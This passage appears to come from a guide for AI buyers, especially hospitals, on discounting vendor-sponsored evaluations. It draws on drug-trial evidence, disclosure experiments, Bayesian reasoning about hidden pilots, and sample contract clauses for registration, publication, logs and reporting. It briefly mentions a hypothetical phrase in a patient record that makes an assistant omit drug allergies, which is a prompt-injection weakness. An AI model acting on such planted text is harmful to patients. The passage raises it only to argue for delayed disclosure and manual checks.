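These posts are labeled as paid, but the label may be easy to miss. FTC staff say that a hashtag can be an adequate disclosure, depending on its wording and position, but that even "#Ad" may be too easy to overlook in a video. The count also doesn't show how many paid posts had no label.

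A post about everyday use can imply that a product is safe without mentioning safety. For example, a parent might be paid to show a chatbot planning meals for a child with a nut allergy. Viewers who see one good menu may conclude that the chatbot handles allergies reliably, although the parent never says so and has no way to know. The video would not show how often the chatbot makes mistakes, whether or not it was labeled as an ad.

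Some paid posts promote the industry's views on policy. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes one post on X that was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a political group with ties to AI executives and investors. A buyer can ignore such posts because they don't describe how a particular system performs.

### Professional groups that take vendors' money

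Professional groups often rely on vendors to sponsor their conferences, and some also rate those vendors' products. NCS4 rated Evolv's product and had Evolv as a conference sponsor, and Ward took part in both the test and the sponsorship discussions. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for evaluators inside AI companies, described earlier, rule out significant side business of this kind. NCS4 says it does not endorse any product, but Evolv used its name as an endorsement.

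The FTC's guides require an expert organisation's endorsement to rest on a proper evaluation. In one of their examples, a chiropractors' association that endorses a mattress can rely on its own experts or on existing standards for mattresses in general, but those standards must not be designed around the advertised mattress's special features. NCS4's criteria would probably not meet this test, because Evolv drafted them and could include features it liked to demonstrate.

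Before relying on a group's rating, a buyer should ask for all of its ratings and a list of its sponsors. If sponsors' products get better ratings than others, the payments may have influenced the ratings, or successful companies may have more money for sponsorship. A buyer can learn more by finding a sponsor that received a bad rating and checking whether the group published that rating in full.

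### Whether disclosure leads people to discount advice

Disclosing who funded a study affects some expert readers. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The summaries varied in trial quality and in whether they named a drug company, a government agency or nobody as the funder. The odds that doctors were willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had.

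The doctors marked down rigorous company-funded trials about as much as weak ones. This is a crude way to use a disclosure, since company funding is less likely to distort a large trial with good safeguards. A buyer who reacted the same way would penalise a vendor for paying for a good study.

Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could study the jar more closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers suggested even higher values when the estimators were going to learn of this incentive.

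The estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate than without the disclosure. Cain and colleagues say advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel that disclosure has freed them from the duty to be fair. The students had no reputation or regulator to worry about, so the effect may be smaller for a university or a testing firm.

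People may also follow advice that they trust less. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), advisers disclosed that they would gain if the listener chose a worse option. Listeners trusted these advisers less but felt more pressure to comply, partly because refusing would have implied that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure weakened when the disclosure came from someone else or when listeners could decide in private.

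Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them, and those who had to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. A duty to disclose may therefore help most before a test begins, when a university centre can still refuse a sponsor's money.

These experiments did not involve AI buyers, but their result about pressure applies most directly to conversations. A hospital manager who hears over dinner that a helpful colleague advises the vendor may find it awkward to question the colleague's praise. The manager should wait until the next day to decide and, before the next such dinner, ask the vendor for a written list of its paid advisers.

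## Deciding how far to discount sponsored results

A buyer who learns that a vendor paid for a study still has to decide how far to discount its results. Medicine has the best figures on this, because researchers have spent decades comparing manufacturer-funded drug trials with trials that had other funding.

### The Cochrane review

The main comparison comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) drew on 75 papers, which cover more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. For a typical paper, researchers sorted the published trials of one type of drug by who had paid for them and counted how many in each group favoured the product.

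The table gives the pooled ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean that sponsored studies and other studies gave the same result equally often.

| Finding | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
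| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. About 14 of those 64 favourable results, or roughly one in five, would be in excess of the independent rate. The ratio does not identify which results those are or measure how much any single result is inflated, so dividing a vendor's figure of 30% fewer errors by 1.27 would not correct it.

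The result for harms matters most to someone judging safety, and it is the least certain. The interval runs from 0.64 to almost 3, so sponsored studies could report favourable results on harms less often than other studies or almost three times as often. Cochrane rated this evidence as very low in quality, compared with moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. Four papers are too few to show whether the early rhBMP-2 articles, which attributed no harm to the product, were typical or extreme.

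Other reviews give much larger numbers that may describe a similar gap. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, an earlier review, found that sponsorship multiplied the odds of a favourable outcome by 4.05. Odds are the number of favourable studies divided by the number of unfavourable ones. If 70% of independent studies are favourable, their odds are 7 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 4.05 would make about 90% of sponsored studies favourable, which is only 1.29 times the independent share. Anyone quoting a figure for sponsorship bias should therefore check whether it is a ratio of odds or of shares.

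### Why quality checks did not explain the gap

Reviewers usually judge a trial with a standard set of questions about its risk of bias:

- Did chance alone decide which patients got which treatment?
- Could the staff who enrolled patients foresee the next assignment?
- Did patients and doctors know who was taking what?
- How many patients dropped out?
- Did the report leave out outcomes that the researchers had planned to measure?

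Sponsored trials do not do worse on this list, as they would if they were simply careless. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on four of the five questions. On the fifth, blinding, sponsored studies did better, using satisfactory methods 1.25 times as often. Similarly, in the earlier review, none of the 13 studies that examined methods rated industry-funded research as poorer.

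These checks are still worth making. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* left out unblinded trials because its researchers had found that such trials favoured the sponsor. But a trial can pass all five checks and still mislead, because none of them covers whether the rival drug was given at a sensible dose, whether the company ran other trials, or whether the conclusion follows from the results.

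An AI study can have the same weakness. Suppose the vendor of the invented medicine-list assistant randomly assigns 40 hospital wards to its own product or a rival's, and hides the product names from the pharmacists who count errors. If the vendor runs the rival product on a model that the rival's maker replaced a year ago, the trial will still get full marks for its methods.

### Comparators, missing trials and wording

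The choice of comparator can decide the result before a trial begins. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. They removed the drugs' names and doses from 30 abstracts of company-funded trials and asked two doctors, who did not know the sponsors, which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had funded them, so some of those conclusions must have been wrong.

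One possible explanation is the choice of doses. By the mid-1990s, studies had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working any better. Its manufacturer tested it at 2 to 6 mg, while several trials by competitors allowed up to 12 mg. Trials that compared other drugs with olanzapine often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Each company could thus make the rival drug look harsher or weaker than it would be in good medical practice. Heres and colleagues stress that most of the problems they found were subtle and that they could not prove any had changed a result. The two people who looked for these problems also knew who had sponsored each trial, which could have affected what they noticed.

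Companies can also leave trials unpublished. Outsiders can rarely count missing trials, but American law requires drug companies to register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in support of an application, and to state in advance how they will analyse it. To count the missing antidepressant trials for *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs and searched for the matching journal articles.

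The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, three were published with those results, and 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues considered positive. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 of 51 trials (94%) presented as positive, while the FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

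If the articles on the 51 published trials had all matched the FDA's verdicts, 37 (73%) would have been positive. Missing trials therefore raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, and misleading articles raised it from 73% to 94%. Nine of the 11 misleading articles omitted the result that the researchers had originally planned to test.

The published articles overstated the drugs' average effect by 32%, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The drugs still did better than placebo in the complete data, so dismissing the whole literature would also have been a mistake. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held trials back or journals had rejected them, but the effect on a reader is the same either way.

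The third route is favourable wording. In Cochrane's figures, the results and conclusions of sponsored studies agreed 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. If they agree in 90% of independent studies, for example, they agree in about 75% of sponsored ones. Heres and colleagues describe an abstract that reported in detail a significant difference in movement problems that favoured the sponsor's drug, but mentioned the side effects that counted against the drug without saying whether those differences were significant. A reader can correct for this bias fairly easily by ignoring the conclusion and reading the tables. Missing trials are harder to correct for, because a careful reading of the published ones will not reveal them.

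### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, use the history of medicine and a mathematical model to show that industry funding can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Their argument assumes only that researchers use different methods and that the field rewards merit. On their account, it is not enough for a vendor to choose honest researchers and leave them alone.

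Suppose ten university teams test medicine-list assistants. Five test with tidy, typed records, and the other five use scanned notes with gaps, which cause more errors. Both methods are defensible, and each team publishes two papers a year. The vendor then gives the five tidy-record teams unconditional grants that let each publish six papers a year, so they now write 30 of the field's 40 annual papers.

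If universities hire researchers in proportion to what each group publishes, three quarters of the next generation will test with tidy records. With the same funding, that generation will use that easier method for 90% of its papers, and the generation after it for 96%. By then a literature review would find near-unanimous agreement that such assistants make few errors, even though nobody had falsified a result or changed a method to please the vendor.

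Public money might not correct this. A fund that rewarded the most productive teams would give three quarters of its first grants to those that used tidy records. *Experimentation by industrial selection* warns that independent funding can make the problem worse without additional restrictions.

The theory shows what could happen but does not measure how often, so it is most useful as a guide to what a reader should ask. A statement that the sponsor had no role in the analysis is relevant to interference, but it does not explain why the sponsor chose that team. The reader should ask what other methods exist and whether they tend to find more errors. Ten sponsored papers that share one convenient method deserve much less weight than ten papers that reach the same result by different methods.

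### The case for a smaller discount

Companies may get better results because they test better products. A manufacturer usually drops weak candidates early and pays for a large trial only when it expects success. If 56% of the products tested by companies worked, compared with 44% of those tested by other researchers, even honest studies would produce Cochrane's ratio of 1.27.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom tested this explanation by examining trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. The drug's quality cannot explain the difference, because the drug was the same, and neither did the observable features of the trials. Unpublished trials accounted for an important part of the difference, and Oostrom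 suggests that registering trials in advance may remove the bias.

In one of Oostrom's examples, reported by ScienceBlog, the drug company Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It came out ahead in only one of three trials with other funding. With so few trials, luck alone would produce such a gap about one time in eight, so the argument depends on the full set of 509 trials.

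A second defence of sponsored trials is that companies often run them well. Heres and colleagues credit companies with reliable randomisation, careful data management and regular audits. The nine trials in their sample without company funding had between nine and 113 patients in each group, and small trials can easily miss a real difference. A buyer who preferred a 12-patient independent study to a 1,200-patient sponsored one might avoid a modest bias but accept much more random error.

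Readers may also discount too much. In Kesselheim's experiment, doctors applied about the same discount to strong and weak company-funded trials. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding.

But some suspicion may be reasonable even when a trial looks rigorous. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a reader cannot see withheld data, unpublished failures or a ghostwriter. If these are more common in company-funded work, it is rational to trust that work less, although nobody knows by how much. The same article warns against assuming that other funders have no interests.

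It is also unclear how strongly readers react outside an experiment. In Kesselheim's study, 269 of the 503 doctors approached took part, according to NEJM Clinician. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that the participants knew the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying the role of funding. Some may have been more suspicious than they would be at work.

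Two other experiments found little or no reaction to funding disclosures. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports that Dutch psychiatrists gave abstracts an average credibility score of 4.64 with a disclosure of industry funding and 4.76 without one, a difference that could easily be chance. They rated abstracts with negative results as more credible than those with positive results (5.10 versus 4.29). *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its staff will discount sponsored results sensibly, or at all, once they have read who paid.

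### Sponsored and independent studies of AI

Very few studies have compared sponsored and independent evaluations of the same kind of AI system. One of them, *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, pooled studies of software for detecting broken bones on X-rays, four with industry funding and 11 without.

| | Industry-funded (4 studies) | Not industry-funded (11 studies) |
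|---|---|---|
| Fractures detected | 94% (89% to 97%) | 89% (82% to 94%) |
| Patients without a fracture correctly cleared | 86% (83% to 90%) | 90% (87% to 93%) |

Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a fracture, the software would miss 12 fractures and raise 112 false alarms at the sponsored studies' rates. At the other studies' rates, it would miss 22 and raise 80. A lower threshold for raising an alarm would produce this pattern of fewer missed fractures and more false alarms. The ranges overlap, and results varied widely within both groups. The comparison therefore does not establish a sponsorship bias, but with four sponsored studies it could not rule one out.

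Other reviews link favourable claims to manufacturers without measuring how strong the link is. For software that reads brain scans for signs of stroke, *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* found that most of the literature was independent. But the most favourable claims about the newer task of finding blockages in medium-sized arteries often came from manufacturers' technical briefs or pilot studies. Independent tests that compared products directly, such as those of Aidoc and RapidAI, generally found that the products performed similarly.

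*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, flags vendor-funded studies and tells readers to weight them accordingly. It gives no figure for the weight, and there is currently little evidence to support one.

Some fields have too few independent studies for a good comparison with sponsored ones. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 commercial products that analyse images of the eye. Only 50 of the studies (38%) were independent of the manufacturer, and people affiliated with manufacturers had co-written 80 of the other 81. Seven products had no published peer-reviewed evidence. Only ten studies compared two or more products, so comparing sponsored with independent studies would mostly mean comparing different products.

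It is also hard to say which evaluations of frontier models are unsponsored. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the company controls the terms whether or not it invites the evaluator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compared twelve evaluation projects, but had to judge their independence from visible signs because the contracts were not public.

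### Why the drug ratio does not carry over

The effect of sponsorship varies even within health research, so Cochrane's 1.27 is an unreliable stand-in until someone produces a figure for AI. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a study of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which manufacturer funding raised the odds of a favourable outcome four to eight times. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies, of which five found an association with sponsorship and six did not.

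The drug ratio also depends on cleanly separating sponsored trials from independent ones, which is possible because most trial reports declare their funding. AI vendors often sponsor studies with credits, discounts or early access, which a published report may not mention. Hidden ties would make the bias look smaller than it is. Suppose sponsored studies favour the product 75% of the time and truly independent ones 50%, a ratio of 1.5. If 40% of the studies labelled independent have a hidden tie, that group will favour the product 60% of the time, and the measured ratio will fall to 1.25.

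Drug trials and AI studies also have different safeguards. A drug company has to describe its pivotal trials to a regulator in advance, which limits what it can hide from the regulator, if not from doctors. The vendor of a programming assistant or a gunshot detector may have no such duty, so AI studies could be more biased than drug trials. But a buyer can often test software on its own records within weeks, while no hospital can repeat a drug trial. That may discourage some exaggeration, though nobody has measured which effect is larger.

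Finally, the 1.27 figure is about whether drugs work. Someone judging the safety of an AI system would need the corresponding figure for harms, which is too uncertain to use even for drugs.

### Two trials of AI tutors

Two trials of AI tutors published in 2026 show how hard it is to isolate a sponsor's effect. They measured learning, but the same difficulty arises in safety studies.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Google's own tutor with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Classes that used it for eight weeks gained 0.26 standard deviations more in mathematics than other classes. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports a trial, paid for by foundations and research councils, of the education charity Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

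The vendor's trial found an effect at least three times as large as the other trial's, but the difference is hard to attribute to sponsorship because nearly everything else about the two trials differed too. In Sierra Leone, teachers built whole lessons around the tutor, and students worked with it in pairs. In Tennessee, students who were behind in mathematics could click on the tutor during remedial sessions, and the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days. The control groups also differed, since many of the Tennessee control students used other mathematics software.

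Google also registered its plan in advance and hired an outside company to write and run the tests, precautions that many sponsors do not take. The trial's 95% confidence interval, 0.03 to 0.49, is wide enough to include the Tennessee result. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the data are not available for public use, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Sponsorship might explain much of the gap between the two trials or none of it. To find out, researchers would need several trials of the same tutor in similar schools with different funders, the kind of comparison Oostrom could make for antidepressants.

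The Tennessee trial also shows that a vendor can describe research favourably even when it did not fund it. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, chose to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The average gain for all students assigned to the programme was about half that. Khan says openly that the larger figure comes from a secondary analysis. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice without AI, so even the smaller figure is weak evidence for the AI tutor.

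### A discount for hidden pilots

Without a reliable ratio for AI, a buyer can work out a discount by looking at what the sponsor was able to do and estimating how often an unsafe system would have received the same report.

Suppose a buyer thinks the medicine-list assistant is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe system passes a pilot 90% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time by luck. An independent tester runs one pilot, and the assistant passes. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems, 90 safe and 30 unsafe would pass, so the probability that this one is safe is 90 in 120, or 75%.

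Suppose the vendor runs three pilots and needs only one success to show the buyer. A safe system fails all three 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so its vendor has a pass to show 99.9% of the time. An unsafe system fails all three 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so its vendor has a pass to show 65.7% of the time. Given a pass, the probability that the assistant is safe is 99.9 ÷ (99.9 + 65.7), or about 60%.

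This pass is weaker evidence because an unsafe system would now produce one about two times in three. The table adds some other cases.

| What the buyer sees | Chance of this if the system is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent pilot, which it passed | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| One pass, from a vendor that ran three pilots | 99.9% | 65.7% | 60% |
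| One pass, from a vendor that ran ten pilots | Almost 100% | 97.2% | 51% |
| All three pilots, of which it passed one | 2.7% | 44.1% | 6% |
| All three pilots, all of which it passed | 72.9% | 2.7% | 96% |

The last two rows show how much the hidden results matter. A buyer who sees one pass and knows only that the vendor ran three pilots should put the probability of safety at 60%. That probability drops to 6% if the other two pilots failed and rises to 96% if they passed. Asking for those two results is far more useful than arguing about how far to discount the first.

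A buyer often does not know how many pilots there were. If one pilot and three pilots seem equally likely, a pass raises the probability of safety to about 66%. The calculation also assumes that the pilots are independent. If all three used the same ward and staff, they would tend to pass or fail together, and the probability would lie between 60% and 75%.

No single discount is right for every buyer, because buyers start with different evidence. A buyer who initially puts the chance that the system is safe at only 20% should raise it to 43% after one independent pass, but only to 28% after a pass picked from three.

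AI developers have used this kind of selection on a larger scale. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes earlier research that found Meta privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4. Simulations in that research suggested that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points. On the leaderboard's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of direct comparisons, so selection alone could make a developer's model look clearly better than an equal rival.

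The same method can account for the other ways sponsorship biases results. Suppose the vendor runs a single pilot but picks an easy hospital, where a safe system passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 60%. A pass then raises the probability of safety to only 61%, nearly the same as for a pass picked from three ordinary pilots. An unfair comparator would have a similar effect, because it would help a poor system pass.

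A hard test can more than make up for a sponsor's influence. Suppose pharmacists check every list against the patient's records, so that an unsafe system passes only 10% of the time. Even if the vendor runs three such pilots and reports only a success, the probability that the system is safe is 79%, higher than if it had passed the easier pilot run independently. This supports Kesselheim and colleagues' view that a study's methods should usually count for more than who paid for it.

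A vendor's admission that a pilot failed needs no such discount, because the vendor has little reason to invent a failure. One failed pilot would lower the probability of safety from 50% to about 13%. If the vendor confirms that it ran three pilots but cannot show that any of them passed, the probability falls to about 0.3%.

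## Writing contracts and study rules that protect the evidence

If a vendor had to register all its pilots in advance, a buyer who saw one good result would know to ask about the others. Several safeguards work even when the vendor pays for the study, and registration has to come first.

### Before the study

The vendor and the deployer should publish the study plan before the first user logs in. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government register, accepts health studies, and the nonprofit Open Science Framework accepts studies in any field for free. The plan should be detailed enough for readers to spot later changes. If it lists the outcomes only as "safety and satisfaction", the vendor can present almost any measure as a planned outcome.

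Suppose a product has no effect and a study tracks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is about 40%. If the study plan names one main measure, the chance that it looks good by luck is 5%.

The parties should settle the definition of harm at the same time. In the invented study of the medicine-list assistant, the vendor's analysts counted only errors that reached a patient and divided them by the number of times staff opened the software. This clause would have stopped both choices:

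> Before the study starts, the parties will publish a plan that names every site, the dates, the software version, the main outcome and the method of analysis. A serious error is any drug or dose on a draft list that could put a patient in hospital if staff followed the list, even if someone catches the error. Two pharmacists who do not work for the vendor will decide which errors qualify. The parties will divide the number of serious errors by the number of lists drafted. They will publish any change to the plan, with its date and the reason.

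The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, gives similar advice for laboratory tests of AI models in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance tells evaluators to define precisely, in advance, what they are measuring. If they refine a test as they go, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guidance covers only automated tests, but a hospital study can keep the same kind of record.

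The evidence from medicine for registering outcomes in advance is encouraging but indirect. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 later trials, which had registered their main outcome in advance, only two did. Ordinary heart care had also improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

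Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) found that only 147 of 323 trials were adequately registered. In 31% of those 147, the main outcome in the article differed from the registered one. A sponsor can also register several plans and mention only the successful one. The Open Science Framework lets researchers keep a plan private for up to four years, which protects an unreleased product but makes this selective reporting easier. The contract should therefore set the date when the plan becomes public.

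Leading medical journals have enforced registration since 2005 by refusing to publish trials that did not register before enrolling patients. A vendor that publishes on its own website does not need a journal, so buyers have to enforce registration themselves, for example by excluding unregistered studies from their safety cases. Writing the study plan takes a few days, and researchers can still report unplanned findings as long as they label them as unplanned.

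### The right to publish

In the invented example, a pharmacist's report of wrong doses on a children's ward never appeared because the vendor asked for a delay with no end date. A deadline would have prevented that:

> The deployer may publish the results, whatever they are. It will send the vendor a draft 30 days before publication. The vendor may correct facts and may ask the deployer to remove source code, unreleased features or unfixed security weaknesses from the draft. For an unfixed security weakness, it may ask for one further delay of up to 60 days. Error rates, examples of errors and screenshots that show them are not confidential. If the vendor does not reply in time, the deployer may publish. The report will list every change made at the vendor's request.

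Buyers can sign away this right by accident. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) contains sample contract language for American healthcare organisations. Its contributors included manufacturers such as Philips and Boston Scientific as well as hospitals and insurers. The sample confidentiality clause protects "performance benchmarks" along with the model's architecture, and suggests that the duty of confidentiality last five years after the contract ends. Another sample clause guarantees a minimum accuracy. A hospital that copied both could hold the vendor to an accuracy figure but might need the vendor's permission to tell anyone that the system had fallen short of that figure.

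Medicine's experience suggests that journal rules are not enough. In 2001 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would not consider studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Yet Gøtzsche and colleagues found such terms in trial plans from 2004, and editors could not easily tell who was breaking the rule because few articles mentioned them. Attaching the publication clause to the registered plan would let any reader check it.

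A vendor can still get around the publication clause. It might send 200 "factual corrections" that soften the conclusions, so the report should list the changes. It might also hint that next year's discount depends on goodwill, which no publication clause prevents. An honest vendor that accepts the clause risks having a bad result published. Some vendors will refuse to take part on those terms, and a buyer should consider that refusal when deciding how much to rely on the studies those vendors do publish.

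### Warnings and logs

A report of danger should not have to wait for a paper:

> Nothing in this contract limits what the deployer or its staff may tell a regulator, a safety organisation or another user of the product about a fault or harm. They need no permission and may include screenshots and logs, after removing personal data where the law requires it. The vendor will warn every customer with the affected version within three days of confirming a serious fault. The vendor will not end the contract or raise the price because of a report.

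The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide has a shorter version, which preserves each party's "obligation to report safety events to regulatory authorities". This is useful, but it protects only legally required reports to regulators. It would not protect a hospital that wanted to warn another hospital. The American rule on communications about hospital software covers some of this gap, but only for certified products.

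No medical study in this field has measured how many more reports arrive after a secrecy clause is removed. The effect may be modest, since doctors leave most adverse drug reactions unreported even when they are free to report them. Without the clause, a customer may also blame the vendor's software for a user's mistake. The vendor can respond by publishing its own account, which is a better remedy than a secrecy clause.

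The deployer needs the logs as well, because they supply the denominator for any error rate:

> The deployer owns the record of every use, including the input, the output, the time, the software version and any correction by staff. The deployer may export the record at any time in a common format and may publish totals. The vendor will keep its copy until the deployer confirms that the deployer has a complete copy.

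The Council's sample language is strong here. It gives the customer ownership of inputs, outputs and feedback, and requires the vendor to supply system logs after an incident. But it also requires the vendor to destroy all customer data, including backups and logs, when the contract ends. That protects patients' privacy but could erase the only record of a fault discovered a year later. The last sentence of the clause above is meant to prevent this.

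A vendor could technically comply by handing over unreadable files, or logs that leave out the alerts staff dismissed. The deployer can test for this in the first month by exporting a week of records and comparing them with its own. Storing the records costs little, but the deployer will have to budget for keeping patient data secure.

### After the study

Missing sites and missing outcomes are hard to notice once a report is out. A deadline and a full list make them visible:

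> Within 12 months of the last recorded use, the parties will publish the result for every outcome and every site in the plan, including sites that stopped early.

American law sets a similar one-year deadline for many clinical trials. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had posted results on time, and 36% had posted none. The government could fine late sponsors but had not done so. A contract can tie money to publication more directly. The vendor could place the last tenth of the study fee with a third party, which would release it to the deployer once the full results were public, whether good or bad.

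Disclosure of payments has to cover more than cash. Foley & Lardner's *Key Contractual Considerations for Health AI and Hospital Collaborations*, an article by an American law firm, describes start-ups that offer hospitals free or cheap pilots in exchange for data and insights. A hospital in such a deal could truthfully write that it had received no payment. (The firm also warns that discounts may raise problems under US laws against healthcare fraud.) The clause therefore has to name the other forms:

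> Every report of the study will state what and how much the vendor and its affiliates gave or promised the deployer and the authors in the past three years, including money, credits, discounts, access, shares and jobs. Each report will also name everyone who wrote or edited a draft. The parties will keep all drafts for five years.

The drafts matter because they show who removed what, as the tracked changes did in the Evolv case.

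Self-disclosure works better when someone else keeps a record to check it against. Since 2013, American law has required makers of drugs and medical devices to record what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the figures. In 2018 ProPublica and the *New York Times* used such records to show that the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had left millions of dollars in company payments out of his research articles. He called the omissions unintentional and resigned. Most AI vendors have no such duty, but they could voluntarily list the studies they support, giving payments in broad ranges if they don't want one customer to learn another's discount. Even with full disclosure, readers must judge how much less to trust a study, and the experiments described earlier suggest they do this badly.

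Reanalysis is the most expensive safeguard because a hospital usually cannot post patient records online, so it needs a secure system for sharing them and someone to run it. After Medtronic released patient records on its bone-growth protein, two outside teams used them to confirm that the early articles had under-reported harms.

> For five years after publication, the deployer will give qualified researchers secure access to the records behind the results, with patients' names removed. A data committee independent of both parties will decide who qualifies. Neither party will have the right to approve the researchers' conclusions.

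### Secrets, security and small firms

The contract should expressly exclude test results from confidentiality, because a court might otherwise treat unpublished results as confidential. Vendors will object that error rates are trade secrets, but a competitor learns almost nothing about how a model works from the fact that it makes five serious errors per 1,000 lists. The figure has commercial value mainly because it could put off buyers, which is a reason to publish it.

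Security is a stronger objection to publication. If a hospital discovered that a certain phrase in a patient's record made the assistant omit drug allergies, publishing the phrase would help anyone who wanted to cause harm. The publication clause allows up to 90 days in total for a fix, a common limit when researchers report weaknesses in ordinary software. In the meantime, without revealing the phrase, the deployer can warn other hospitals to check allergies by hand.

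For a small firm, the main expense is checking for errors, since registration and disclosure cost far less. If pharmacists spend five minutes reviewing each of 2,000 lists, the work takes about 167 hours and costs about $13,000 at $80 an hour. The effort should also match the danger. The Health Sector Coordinating Council sorts AI systems into four levels of impact, placing e-mail autocomplete in the lowest and automated medication dosing in the second highest. Every clause above is justified for a dosing tool, but none is necessary for autocomplete.

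A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get all of these clauses. It should then insist on the ones about warnings and logs, because those protect it every day, even if nobody runs a formal study.

### Europe's ban on promotional studies

European drug law goes beyond disclosure and forbids some marketing studies. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), in a chapter that took effect in 2012, bars a company from running a safety study of an approved medicine if "the act of conducting the study promotes the use of a medicinal product". The company may pay doctors only for their time and expenses, and it must send the authorities a final report within 12 months after data collection ends.

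The ban covers non-interventional studies, in which doctors treat patients as they normally would and the company collects the data. ADVANTAGE assigned its patients to a drug at random, so the ban would not have applied to it.

Advance review covers even fewer studies, because it is required only when a regulator has ordered the study. The company must then submit its plan and wait for approval. The authority has 60 days to respond and can object if the study would promote the medicine or if its design cannot meet its aims. The European Medicines Agency's guide *Post-authorisation safety studies (PASS)* explains that the company also needs approval for later changes that could affect the results, such as a new main objective. A company doesn't need approval under these rules for a study it starts on its own initiative, although national authorities may ask to see the plan. Seeding studies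 are normally voluntary, so most of them do not require advance review, even though they are the studies most likely to need it.

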